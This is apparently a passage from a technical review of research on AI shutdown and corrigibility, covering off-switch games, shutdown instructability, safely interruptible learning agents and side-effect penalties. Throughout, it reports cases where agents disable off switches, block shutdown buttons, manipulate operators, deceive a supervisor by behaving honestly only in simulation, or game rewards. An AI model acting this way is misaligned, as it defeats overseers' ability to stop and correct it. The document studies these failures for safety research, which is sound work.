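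People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To model this, Russell and his co-authors let the human approve an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, she stops the good action in the example 12% of the time and lets the bad one through 2% of the time, so waiting is worth about 7.9. With β = 10, the rates are 27% and 12%, and waiting is worth only 6.3. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

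Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the human's probability of approving rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her corrections due to the information they carry, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss her corrections would cause if they were random.

A designer might therefore make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Russell and his co-authors calculate that this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in the game. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Learning can also make the robot less willing to defer while the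 switch still works, because a robot that becomes surer of its actions falls in a lower row of the table, where a human with the same error rate may no longer be reliable enough.

### An error in the robot's own goal

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty with the standard device for such games, a fictitious player called Nature who draws U from a distribution known to both sides. In an actual system, programmers would have to write down the prior (what the robot believes before it has any evidence) and how rewards depend on what the human wants, and they could get either wrong.

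*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI system whose reward function may contain a sign error. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's true value and can recommend an action. The system has the correct reward function nine times out of ten, but in the tenth a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty system then rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases, so no recommendation can change its choice. The error and the −50 outcome coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected value. No other case is worth more than 2, so she expects a loss whatever she does.

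Carey then tries to rescue the game with a shutdown command:

| Change to the system | What the faulty system does | Best expected value for the human |
|---|---|---|
| It may shut down when told to | Ignores the command | Negative |
| Fixed code makes it obey the command | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Fixed code, but it can avoid the situation where the command works | Avoids it | Negative |
| As above, plus a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the sound system | 0 |
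| As above, but with compensation for shutting down, and avoidance costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same compensation, but avoidance brings a small gain | Avoids it | Negative |

The last two rows show the same weakness of utility indifference as the warehouse robot's cable.

None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem. The faulty system assigns zero probability to the human's objection being right, like the robot in the bottom row of the earlier table. Carey says that a wrong prior causes the same problem, and the earlier numbers confirm this. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.9, but the programmers set the robot's prior at 0.99, and the human errs 5% of the time. Waiting is actually worth 8.45 and acting 7, but the robot calculates about 9.4 for waiting and 9.7 for acting, so it acts.

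Carey considers a safeguard by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which the system checks its own model by obeying for a trial period and testing how well the model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are bad, the system keeps obeying. But suppose the system treats two different actions as one and always performs the worse of the two. The human will order the better action every time, and the system will score its predictions as perfect. It will then pass the test and perform the worse action indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the human won't be able to shut the system down.

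A shutdown button is meant for cases where other assurances have failed, so Carey objects to a design in which the button works only if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all free of critical errors. He asks for a guarantee that rests on one small module that monitors for the shutdown command, can override everything else, and is simple enough to verify rigorously. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. These properties should hold even if much of the rest of the system is wrong.

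Verifying the module's code is an ordinary engineering task compared with verifying a prior over human values. The requirements about incentives are much harder to verify because they concern the whole system, including the parts that may be faulty. Without them, the fixed code can work perfectly and the system can still bypass it, as the third row of Carey's table shows. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe a system that meets the requirements, but he does not construct one.

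### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even with a perfectly rational human and no programming errors, the robot may have reason not to wait for the human's decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. They look for the pair of policies, one for each player, that gives the highest expected payoff.

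In the first example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files on a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the operating system has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running old code on the new version fails harmlessly, with a payoff of −1, but running new code on the old version crashes the computer, with a payoff of −5.

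If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which averages 1. The user does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Deferring less often makes each question more informative, because the user then knows that the code is new and can answer accordingly.

If secrecy is the problem, telling the human more looks like the cure. Garber and colleagues show that it can reduce deference. In their second example there are three equally likely versions, and the code is equally likely to be of type A or type B:

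| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for the user to approve on version 2.0. This plan has an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B, which she refuses on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, because the code runs in every case except the disastrous one. If the assistant still asked every time, the better-informed user could average at most 7/6.

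If the human has all the information the AI system has, always waiting for the human is one of the system's best plans. If the system has all the human's information, it can do just as well by never waiting. When each has information the other lacks, the system may wait less if it is given less information or allowed to send the human a message first. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message takes the system from always waiting to almost never waiting. But if the system can report everything it has seen, always waiting is again one of its best plans.

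The plan with less asking gives the human a higher payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may leave out part of what people want, in which case the highest payoff isn't the best outcome. They say they don't know how often such cases arise in practice. Still, their examples refute the general rule that a machine defers more when the human is better informed, so a proof of deference could not rely on that rule.

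### Turning down free information

The case for waiting resembles a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. He showed that someone never expects to do worse by learning before she chooses if she maximises expected utility, can learn without giving anything up and is certain to update her beliefs by conditionalisation, which means replacing each probability with the probability given the new evidence. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) asks whether an AI system would satisfy these premises.

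The agent might not maximise expected utility. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may prefer not to learn, because the evidence could mislead it. The same can happen to an agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. Neth thinks designers could have good reasons to build such agents, since many people are wary of risk and ambiguity themselves.

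The premise that the agent is certain it will update by conditionalising is even stronger. Exact conditionalisation is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, and a real system would have to approximate it. A sufficiently advanced agent would also realise that its updating could go wrong. If an agent gives any probability to not conditionalising, maximising expected utility will require it to refuse free information in some situations.

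That situation need not be a choice about an off switch. In the example where waiting beats acting by 9 to 7, a slight doubt about updating would not make acting the better choice. It could more easily do so when the margin is thin, as in another of Neth's examples. An assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice, who could value it at anything between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking outright has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Rob is certain to learn what she prefers.

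Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice over a noisy line. If the line swaps yes and no at rate e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is less than booking without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. Above that rate, Rob will book without asking even if Alice is perfectly rational and he has the right prior.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The off-switch game treats the human's good judgement as an assumption about the world, while *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) makes it part of the specification. In its model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, the agent responds, and then the agent and any sub-agents have either shut down or not. The human ends up with utility U, where 0 marks a neutral outcome.

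They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and its sub-agents shut down with probability 1. This must hold even in situations where she would not in fact make the request.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would expect to be better off with the agent shut down. The agent must ensure this with probability 1. She may also request shutdown when it isn't needed.
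- Caution: shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

Caution rules out one way for an agent to escape shutdown without disobeying anyone. The agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable, say by taking over an electricity network, that switching it off would be a disaster, and a vigilant human would then leave it on.

The conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. If, given what she observes, she would expect to do better with the agent shut down, vigilance means that she requests shutdown and obedience means that the agent complies, so her expected utility equals that of shutdown. Otherwise, letting the agent follow its policy is at least as good for her as shutdown. Averaged over everything she might observe, her expected utility is therefore at least that of shutdown, which caution guarantees is at least 0.

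The argument doesn't depend on what the agent wants or believes, so it holds even if the agent has the wrong prior or reward function, as long as the agent behaves in the required way. This answers Carey's earlier objection, but someone now has to show by other means that the agent will behave that way.

An agent could also shut down at the right moments without obeying the human. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then does the opposite of what she asks. The chatbot stops when it should, but if she came to care about having her requests obeyed, it would leave her worse off than if it had shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it remains at least as good as shutdown under every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant.

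Earlier designs meet the definition only under strong assumptions. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes the agent plan both for a shutdown request and for no request, as if its actions could not affect which happens. This fixes the cable case, because keeping the cable scores 10 + 0 and cutting it scores 10.1 − 1,000, so the robot keeps it. But indifference to a request does not require an agent to keep the human well informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which both causal indifference and the original method produce an agent that manipulates its operator. She then fails to request shutdown when she should, and on average she loses 1/4.

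CIRL fails in another case, where a human prefers one of three options and the agent can gain a little by interfering with her report of which one. The agent interferes, then corrects for the distortion it expects. If it expects the wrong distortion, her average utility is −2/3. It would have been 2/3 if the agent had left her alone and done what she asked.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises any given reward subject to the three conditions, and is guaranteed to produce a shutdown-instructable agent if one exists. But two of these conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility function. Anyone who could specify that function could instead build an agent that maximises it, and would have much less need of a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and look to methods that approximate the conditions without full knowledge of human values.

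### Checking vigilance when the agent knows more

Vigilance depends on the agent's policy as well as on the human. In the earlier example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent can tell which it is but the human can't. One agent proposes every such action. Its proposals have an expected value of 7, so the human is vigilant if she lets one go ahead. A second agent has a sign error in its reward and proposes only the bad actions. Its proposals are worth −20, so letting one go ahead is a lapse. The human sees the same proposal and gives the same answer in both cases, so nobody could tell from her conduct alone whether she is vigilant.

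The first agent meets all three conditions, yet one time in ten it does something it knows to be harmful and doesn't tell the human. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. Their formal definition seems weaker than that, because it defines vigilance relative to what the human happens to see. It limits the harm from the agent's silence only on average.

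Having the human press the button more often can make vigilance easy to check. A human who always requests shutdown is vigilant with any agent, and one who approves only plans she can fully evaluate comes close. An auditor could confirm from the records that she followed such a rule. These rules make the agent less useful, however, and a robot from the off-switch game would respond badly to them, since it stops deferring when the human wrongly stops good actions.

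Auditors could also plant cases to which they know the answer. If the human gets 3,000 of them right in a row, the auditors can be about 95% confident that her lapse rate on such cases is below 0.1%. The theorem requires a rate of zero, but its proof still gives a bound that weakens gradually as the rate rises. If lapses occur with probability d and none loses her more than L compared with shutdown, her expected utility is at least −dL. With a lapse rate of 0.1% and a worst loss of 1,000, that is −1. The estimate's accuracy for real cases depends on how closely the planted ones resemble them, and an agent that can tell them apart could behave well whenever it is being tested.

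The remaining option is to narrow the gap in knowledge. Carey and Everitt suggest AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, agents trained to spell out the consequences of their plans, and tools that detect lies by inspecting a network's internal workings. They expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because vigilance with probability 1 is a very strict requirement. In the games of Garber and colleagues, a full report from the AI system solves the problem, but the system shares the human's payoff and so gains nothing by lying. A system with a faulty reward might gain a great deal by lying, so the overseer would need an independent way to check facts that only the system has seen.

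### The five claims with a human in the model

The robot in the off-switch game is required only to serve the human. This leads it to stop when told to if it is uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough. Carey and Everitt explicitly require stopping and state what the human must contribute, but their definition still allows manipulation about matters other than shutdown. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would leave it running because its overall effect is positive.

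Both models include little detail about the world. The off-switch game has a single round, and the robot loses nothing by asking. The game also assumes that the human's preferences are fixed, whereas Neth notes that a proposal might change them and that the robot could gain by making Alice easier to please. Carey and Everitt's model allows for much more, including arbitrary human behaviour and sub-agents that won't stop. Because it is so general, most of the work of applying it lies in describing a particular human.

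The theorems look solid. Their proofs are a few lines long, and a system can meet all their conditions while still doing useful work. In Carey and Everitt's running example, a chatbot that neither manipulates nor disobeys its user is shutdown instructable and has an expected utility of 1/2.

Neth observes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The off-switch theorem therefore has no clear application to these models. Shutdown instructability could apply to them, because its definition concerns behaviour and doesn't require a utility function inside the agent. However, no one can determine from a network's weights whether it meets the three conditions.

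Keeping the guarantee valid over time is harder here than for the indifferent agents, because it can lapse without any change to the code. The off-switch robot defers less as it becomes more certain of what people want. Shutdown instructability holds for a particular agent paired with a particular human, so when a new operator takes over, someone has to establish vigilance again.

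## Learning algorithms that interruption does not bias

The designs discussed so far fix an agent's goal or behaviour before anyone presses the button. But a reinforcement learning agent tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow, so each interruption becomes part of the experience it learns from.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can stay in a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in, for a reward of 1. It rains on half of the trips outside, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it earns nothing for that trip. If a trip takes as long as a round of sorting, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in. Its owners wanted the boxes brought in and only meant to keep the robot dry. If the robot could disable its shutdown button, it could learn to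 do that too, because being shut down reduces its reward.

### Interruption as a temporary policy

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, so that to the learning algorithm it looks as if the agent had chosen a different action. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I gives the probability, in each situation, that an interruption is called for, for example because an operator has sent a signal.
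- The interruption policy π_INT is what the agent does while interrupted, such as standing still or returning to the warehouse.
- The sequence θ_t, with values between 0 and 1, limits how reliably the agent responds.

At time t, the agent's behaviour is a mixture of the interruption policy and its own policy π:

θ_t · I · π_INT + (1 − θ_t · I) · π

Safe interruptibility concerns an agent that learns while people keep interrupting it. At each step, suppose nobody interrupts the agent again. The gap is the difference between the most reward any policy could collect from then on and the reward π would collect. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, some sequence θ_t that rises to 1 makes this gap shrink to zero. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero. A safely interruptible agent should therefore end up acting as if it will never be interrupted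 again.

### One interrupted step under two update rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard learning algorithms. Each keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), which estimate the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, both algorithms move Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards a new estimate.

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)]

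Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over all actions b available in s′, whereas a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

To see the difference, suppose the robot starts each round inside, where it can sort (reward 0.6, which ends the round) or go out (reward 0). Outside, it can carry a box in (reward 1) or return empty-handed (reward 0), and either ends the round. The operator's button makes it return empty-handed. With γ = 0.9, the correct values for an undisturbed robot are 0.6 for sorting, 1 for carrying, 0 for returning and 0.9 for going out.

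Suppose the table already holds these values and α is 0.1. The robot goes out, it rains, and the operator presses the button.

| Algorithm | Value used for the next step | New entry for going out | Long-run entry if the operator interrupts half the trips | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 (best available action) | 0.9 | 0.9 | Go out |
| Sarsa | 0 (action actually taken) | 0.81 | 0.45 | Stay in and sort |
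| Safe Sarsa | 1 (action its own policy would take) | 0.9 | 0.9 | Go out |

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but ordinary Sarsa is not. They also prove that a modified version, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible. Its update draws the next action, a′, from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that the interruption imposed.

The result depends on how the program records the interruption. If it recorded that the robot chose to carry a box and earned nothing, the entry for carrying would fall to 0.5, and even Q-learning would keep the robot inside. The same would happen if a person carried the switched-off robot back, because that is an event in the world, not one of the robot's actions. For the warehouse robot with the pallet, being stopped is a permanent state of the world, so Q-learning would learn to block the button when γ is 0.9. The theorem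 therefore covers only interruptions that consist of actions the agent could have taken itself and from which it resumes.

### Enough exploration, eventually

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can reach any state from any other. Rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate α must shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often while its random exploration decreases to zero.

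Interruptions can interfere with that exploration, so θ_t, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, starts below 1. Under one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state and obeys an interruption with probability 1 − 1/√n. On the hundredth visit, it still ignores an interruption with probability 1/10.

An extreme case shows how slow this can be. Suppose the operator presses the button every time the agent enters a certain state, where it has four actions. If an action is neither the one the interruption selects nor the agent's current best guess, the agent takes it with probability 1/(4n) on the nth visit. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent will try the action infinitely often, but in the first million visits it will try it only 3.6 times on average. Designers can choose a schedule on which the agent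 never ignores more than a tenth of presses, but then that average falls to 0.36. Real operators would interrupt less often, but the theorem gives no bound on the error after any finite amount of training.

### Agents that plan around the button

The definition excludes an agent that collects as much reward as possible given that people will interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example in which an agent can earn 0.9 per step in a safe state, or 1 per step by moving to a state where it may be interrupted and earn nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying in the safe state is worth 1.8, and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. Once the agent obeys interruptions at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes future interruptions into account stays in the safe state.

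Intelligence alone doesn't rule out safe interruptibility. Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent. It doesn't try to avoid interruption because it plans as if its policy will always be carried out, so the proof doesn't cover a planner that models its operator.

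Like an agent made indifferent to shutdown, a safely interruptible agent has no reason to keep its interruption button working. It also does not learn from the operator's objections. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, and if it isn't, the agent will keep going back to the behavior that the operator interrupts.

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) object to simply turning off learning whenever someone presses the button. If this ends the trial, they argue, the agent still collects less reward in total. They propose moving the interrupted agent into a simulation where it seems to keep collecting reward.

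### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested two learning algorithms that use small neural networks instead of tables. In its off-switch environment, an agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. Stepping on a button elsewhere disables this interruption.

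*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the same task to a language-model agent and reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. An interrupted episode scores −100, so the direct route averages −29, and an agent that maximises reward will take the detour to disable the interruption. To measure safety, Leike and colleagues counted only the episodes without an interruption, where the direct route scores 4 points more than the detour.

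Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns from the results of its own current policy, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. They had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the agent carried out rather than the one it had proposed, which is the bookkeeping condition from the table example. Rainbow's success is some evidence that the result extends beyond tables, but the test used only one small grid.

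### What the algorithm optimises

Leike and colleagues linked the difference to the distinction between off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about the best policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the outcome depends on which equation the algorithm's estimates come to satisfy, and that the on-policy/off-policy distinction doesn't predict it.

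Langlois and Everitt add one element to a Markov decision process, a rule that determines the executed action from the agent's policy and the current state. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who examines a network before letting it act. They prove that Q-learning still converges to the best policy for the unmodified world, provided that it keeps visiting every state and action. The same holds for Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy but uses the same repair as Safe Sarsa.

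They also built a test in which a supervisor checks the agent in simulation. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and a random slip sends it to the other task 10% of the time. Doing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 point in either case. When the agent enters the real task, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, aborts the real task with a penalty of 3 points.

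| Algorithm | Disables the off switch in the gridworld | Behaviour under the supervisor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | No | Chooses the real task, tries to cheat and gets caught | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | Chooses the simulated task and cheats there | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Behaves honestly in simulation and cheats in reality | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward. Here they produced an agent that deceives its supervisor in every one of 100 training runs. Q-learning earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it may be the best choice because its failures make the faulty reward obvious.

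Ignoring modifications can lead an agent to accept harmful ones. In another gridworld, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drink it because they ignore the damage to their own future actions, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoid it. Late in the off-switch experiment, Virtual Sarsa also became more likely to disable the switch. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to instability from their fixed learning rate, whereas the theorem requires the rate to shrink.

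### Learning from other agents' interruptions

When several agents learn together, one agent's interruptions can affect what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, but not when Bob's car is so close that he fears a collision. Bob's car can therefore learn to follow too closely, because Adam is then afraid to brake and both cars keep moving fast.

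Agents that adapt to each other may never settle on an optimal policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the condition on the policy agents reach in the limit with one on each update. Given the current value tables, the state and the action, the chance of interruption must not affect what an agent learns from that step. Agents must also keep exploring. Q-learning meets these conditions if every agent observes all the others' actions and records values for their joint actions.

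Interruptions can bias Q-learning if each agent records only its own actions. Suppose two agents earn 1 when they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If an interruption changes one agent's action, it also changes the reward the other receives for its own action. The fix is to signal every agent whenever any agent is interrupted and to delete those steps from the data they learn from. Deleting data can also introduce bias, for instance by making a state look unreachable, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it doesn't when interruptions depend on the situation before the action and not on its outcome. They leave neural networks for later work, warning that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push agents into.

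### Reinforcement learning of language models

Recent research on language models often uses "interruptible" in other senses. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) studies what happens when someone cuts a model's reasoning short or supplies new information partway through, and *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) studies web agents whose users revise a request during a task. Neither paper examines whether training teaches a model to avoid being stopped.

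*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides a closer test by turning the gridworlds into text. Çağatan and Zhao gave four models from 2025 the grid and the available moves without explaining the goal or the rewards. In the off-switch environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the safety measure, about the maximum, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored −17.77 and −45.92. But Qwen's written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. After being shut down, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

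Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, but on four other gridworlds. Their main training method was GRPO, which samples a group of complete attempts at a task and makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO lacks the estimate of the best next action that protects Q-learning. In the off-switch environment, attempts that disable the interruption would score 38 and the others would average −29, so GRPO should favour disabling it once the model has tried doing so.

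Leaving the overridden steps out of the update would not help much. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives that steps with a forced action already contribute nothing to the update in policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. But the earlier decision to walk towards the button or the tile would still get credit or blame for the final score.

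A trained model might also leave the button alone because it never discovers what the button does. In the gridworlds where Çağatan and Zhao trained models, most models settled on the first rewarding strategy they found, and prompts to explore only delayed this. Such good behaviour could disappear once a more capable model explored further.

### The five claims while the agent keeps learning

Safe interruptibility requires that interruptions not distort learning, which is narrower than shutdown compliance. The override stops the agent, and the theorem rules out one way training could teach the agent to resist it. The specification does not cover manipulation for other reasons, sub-agents, or maintenance of the shutdown button.

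The model of the world requires an override that can't be confused with the agent's own actions and that has no other effect on what happens next. Engineers can get close to this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. The operator is harder to fit into the model. Adam's fear of braking was a response to the cars' behaviour, and a single-agent theorem that takes his presses as given would not account for this.

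The theorem is well supported mathematically. Langlois and Everitt prove the result for Q-learning with a separate, more general proof, and the exploration schedules show that an agent can meet all the conditions and still learn its task. The theorem's main weakness is its narrow scope. It covers only finite tables, Rainbow's result is encouraging but limited to one grid, and training methods that reward whole attempts lack the property that the proof relies on.

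This theorem is about continued learning, which threatens most other guarantees. Retraining with the same algorithm therefore doesn't void its guarantee, but switching from Q-learning to GRPO would. A language model can also change its behaviour without any training, for example after reading in its notes that the last three pauses kept it from finishing a task, and no condition on the update rule limits what it does with that information.

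## Penalising side effects: attainable utility preservation

A shutdown button can't undo damage. If the warehouse robot crushes a packing machine on its way to the parcels, the staff can stop the robot and correct its goal, but the machine stays broken. Researchers therefore look for a second guarantee of low impact, which would limit the damage even when the goal is wrong and nobody presses the button in time.

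A goal like "filter spam" is compatible with shutting down the whole internet, as Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out, and a list of forbidden side effects would have to grow with the system's power. They leave the goal alone and subtract a penalty:

U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, R measures impact, and μ sets the weight given to impact. The task score u is capped but R is not, so that no gain on the task can outweigh unlimited impact.

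### A measure, a baseline and a time horizon

Every action changes the world permanently, if only slightly, so "changes little" has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to measure change, what to compare the world with, and how far ahead to look.

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI system was never switched on. To make that world possible, they send the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. One of their measures, "twenty billion questions", records a vast number of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the most that switching the system on changes the probability of any combination of these values. For another measure, they suggest looking at the world some 50 years later.

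Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that a poor choice of baseline or measure creates bad incentives of its own. An older measure asked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases counted the same as breaking one. Their measure, relative reachability, averages over all states how much harder each has become to reach. They tested it with three baselines:

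| Baseline | The world as it would be if... | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | nothing had changed since the agent started | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner eating it |
| Inaction | the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from the belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses effects that take time to appear |

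A longer horizon fixes the last problem. The designer lets both worlds run on with the agent idle, then compares them. Krakovna and colleagues call these runs inaction rollouts.

### The penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact by what the agent could still achieve. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. ∅ stands for doing nothing.

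PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The designer can also use the penalty of some mild action as the scale.

The idea is that breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows what that is.

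### Two auxiliary goals and an off switch

Suppose the staff will switch off the warehouse robot at the end of step 2 unless it has pushed the pallet in front of the button. The discount factor is 0.9 and each parcel gives a reward of 1. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot is running. The other gives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a charging point, which is one step's drive away. Sorting parcels affects neither goal, so normal work is not penalised.

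| When the robot blocks the button | Auxiliary values if it blocks | Auxiliary values if it does nothing | Penalty | Scale | λ needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 10 + 8.1 | 1 + 0 | 17.1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Step 1 | 10 + 8.1 | 10 + 7.29 | 0.81 | 17.29 | about 150 |
| Step 1, with rollouts past the deadline | 10 + 9 | 0 + 0 | 19 | 17.29 | about 6.5 |

At step 2, blocking the button gains the robot 8 more parcels' worth of reward than sorting one last parcel would, and the penalty outweighs this gain if λ is above 8/17.1. But at step 1, a robot that does nothing could still block the button one step later, and the auxiliary values are calculated as if it would, so the penalty for blocking at step 1 is very small. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the robot blocks the button at step 1 and avoids the large penalty at step 2.

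Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which disabling the switch early incurs a penalty of 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their default discount factor of 0.996. Rollouts fix this, provided they extend past the moment of shutdown.

The example also shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Blocking the button raises both auxiliary values, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero.

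### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary goals. Each gridworld tested whether the agent would avoid one behaviour: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. An agent that planned with a perfect world model and the AUP penalty avoided all five. An agent without a penalty failed the crate, person and switch tests. Relative reachability, with its penalty on losses and its inaction baseline, failed the switch and vase tests.

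A model-free AUP agent, which could not compute rollouts, disabled the switch unless the penalty strength λ was above 1. But in four of the five worlds, the task is to reach a goal square. Reaching it ends the episode, and with it every auxiliary goal, so finishing is worth 1 − λ. That value is negative when λ is above 1, so an agent with a penalty strong enough to protect the switch would never finish its task in those worlds.

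Krakovna and colleagues also found that, with the inaction baseline, penalising only losses let the agent disable its switch, but penalising any change prevented this. They add that this result doesn't hold in the off-switch gridworld of Leike and colleagues, where an interruption holds the agent in place instead of ending the episode. So the protection depends on how the model represents a shutdown.

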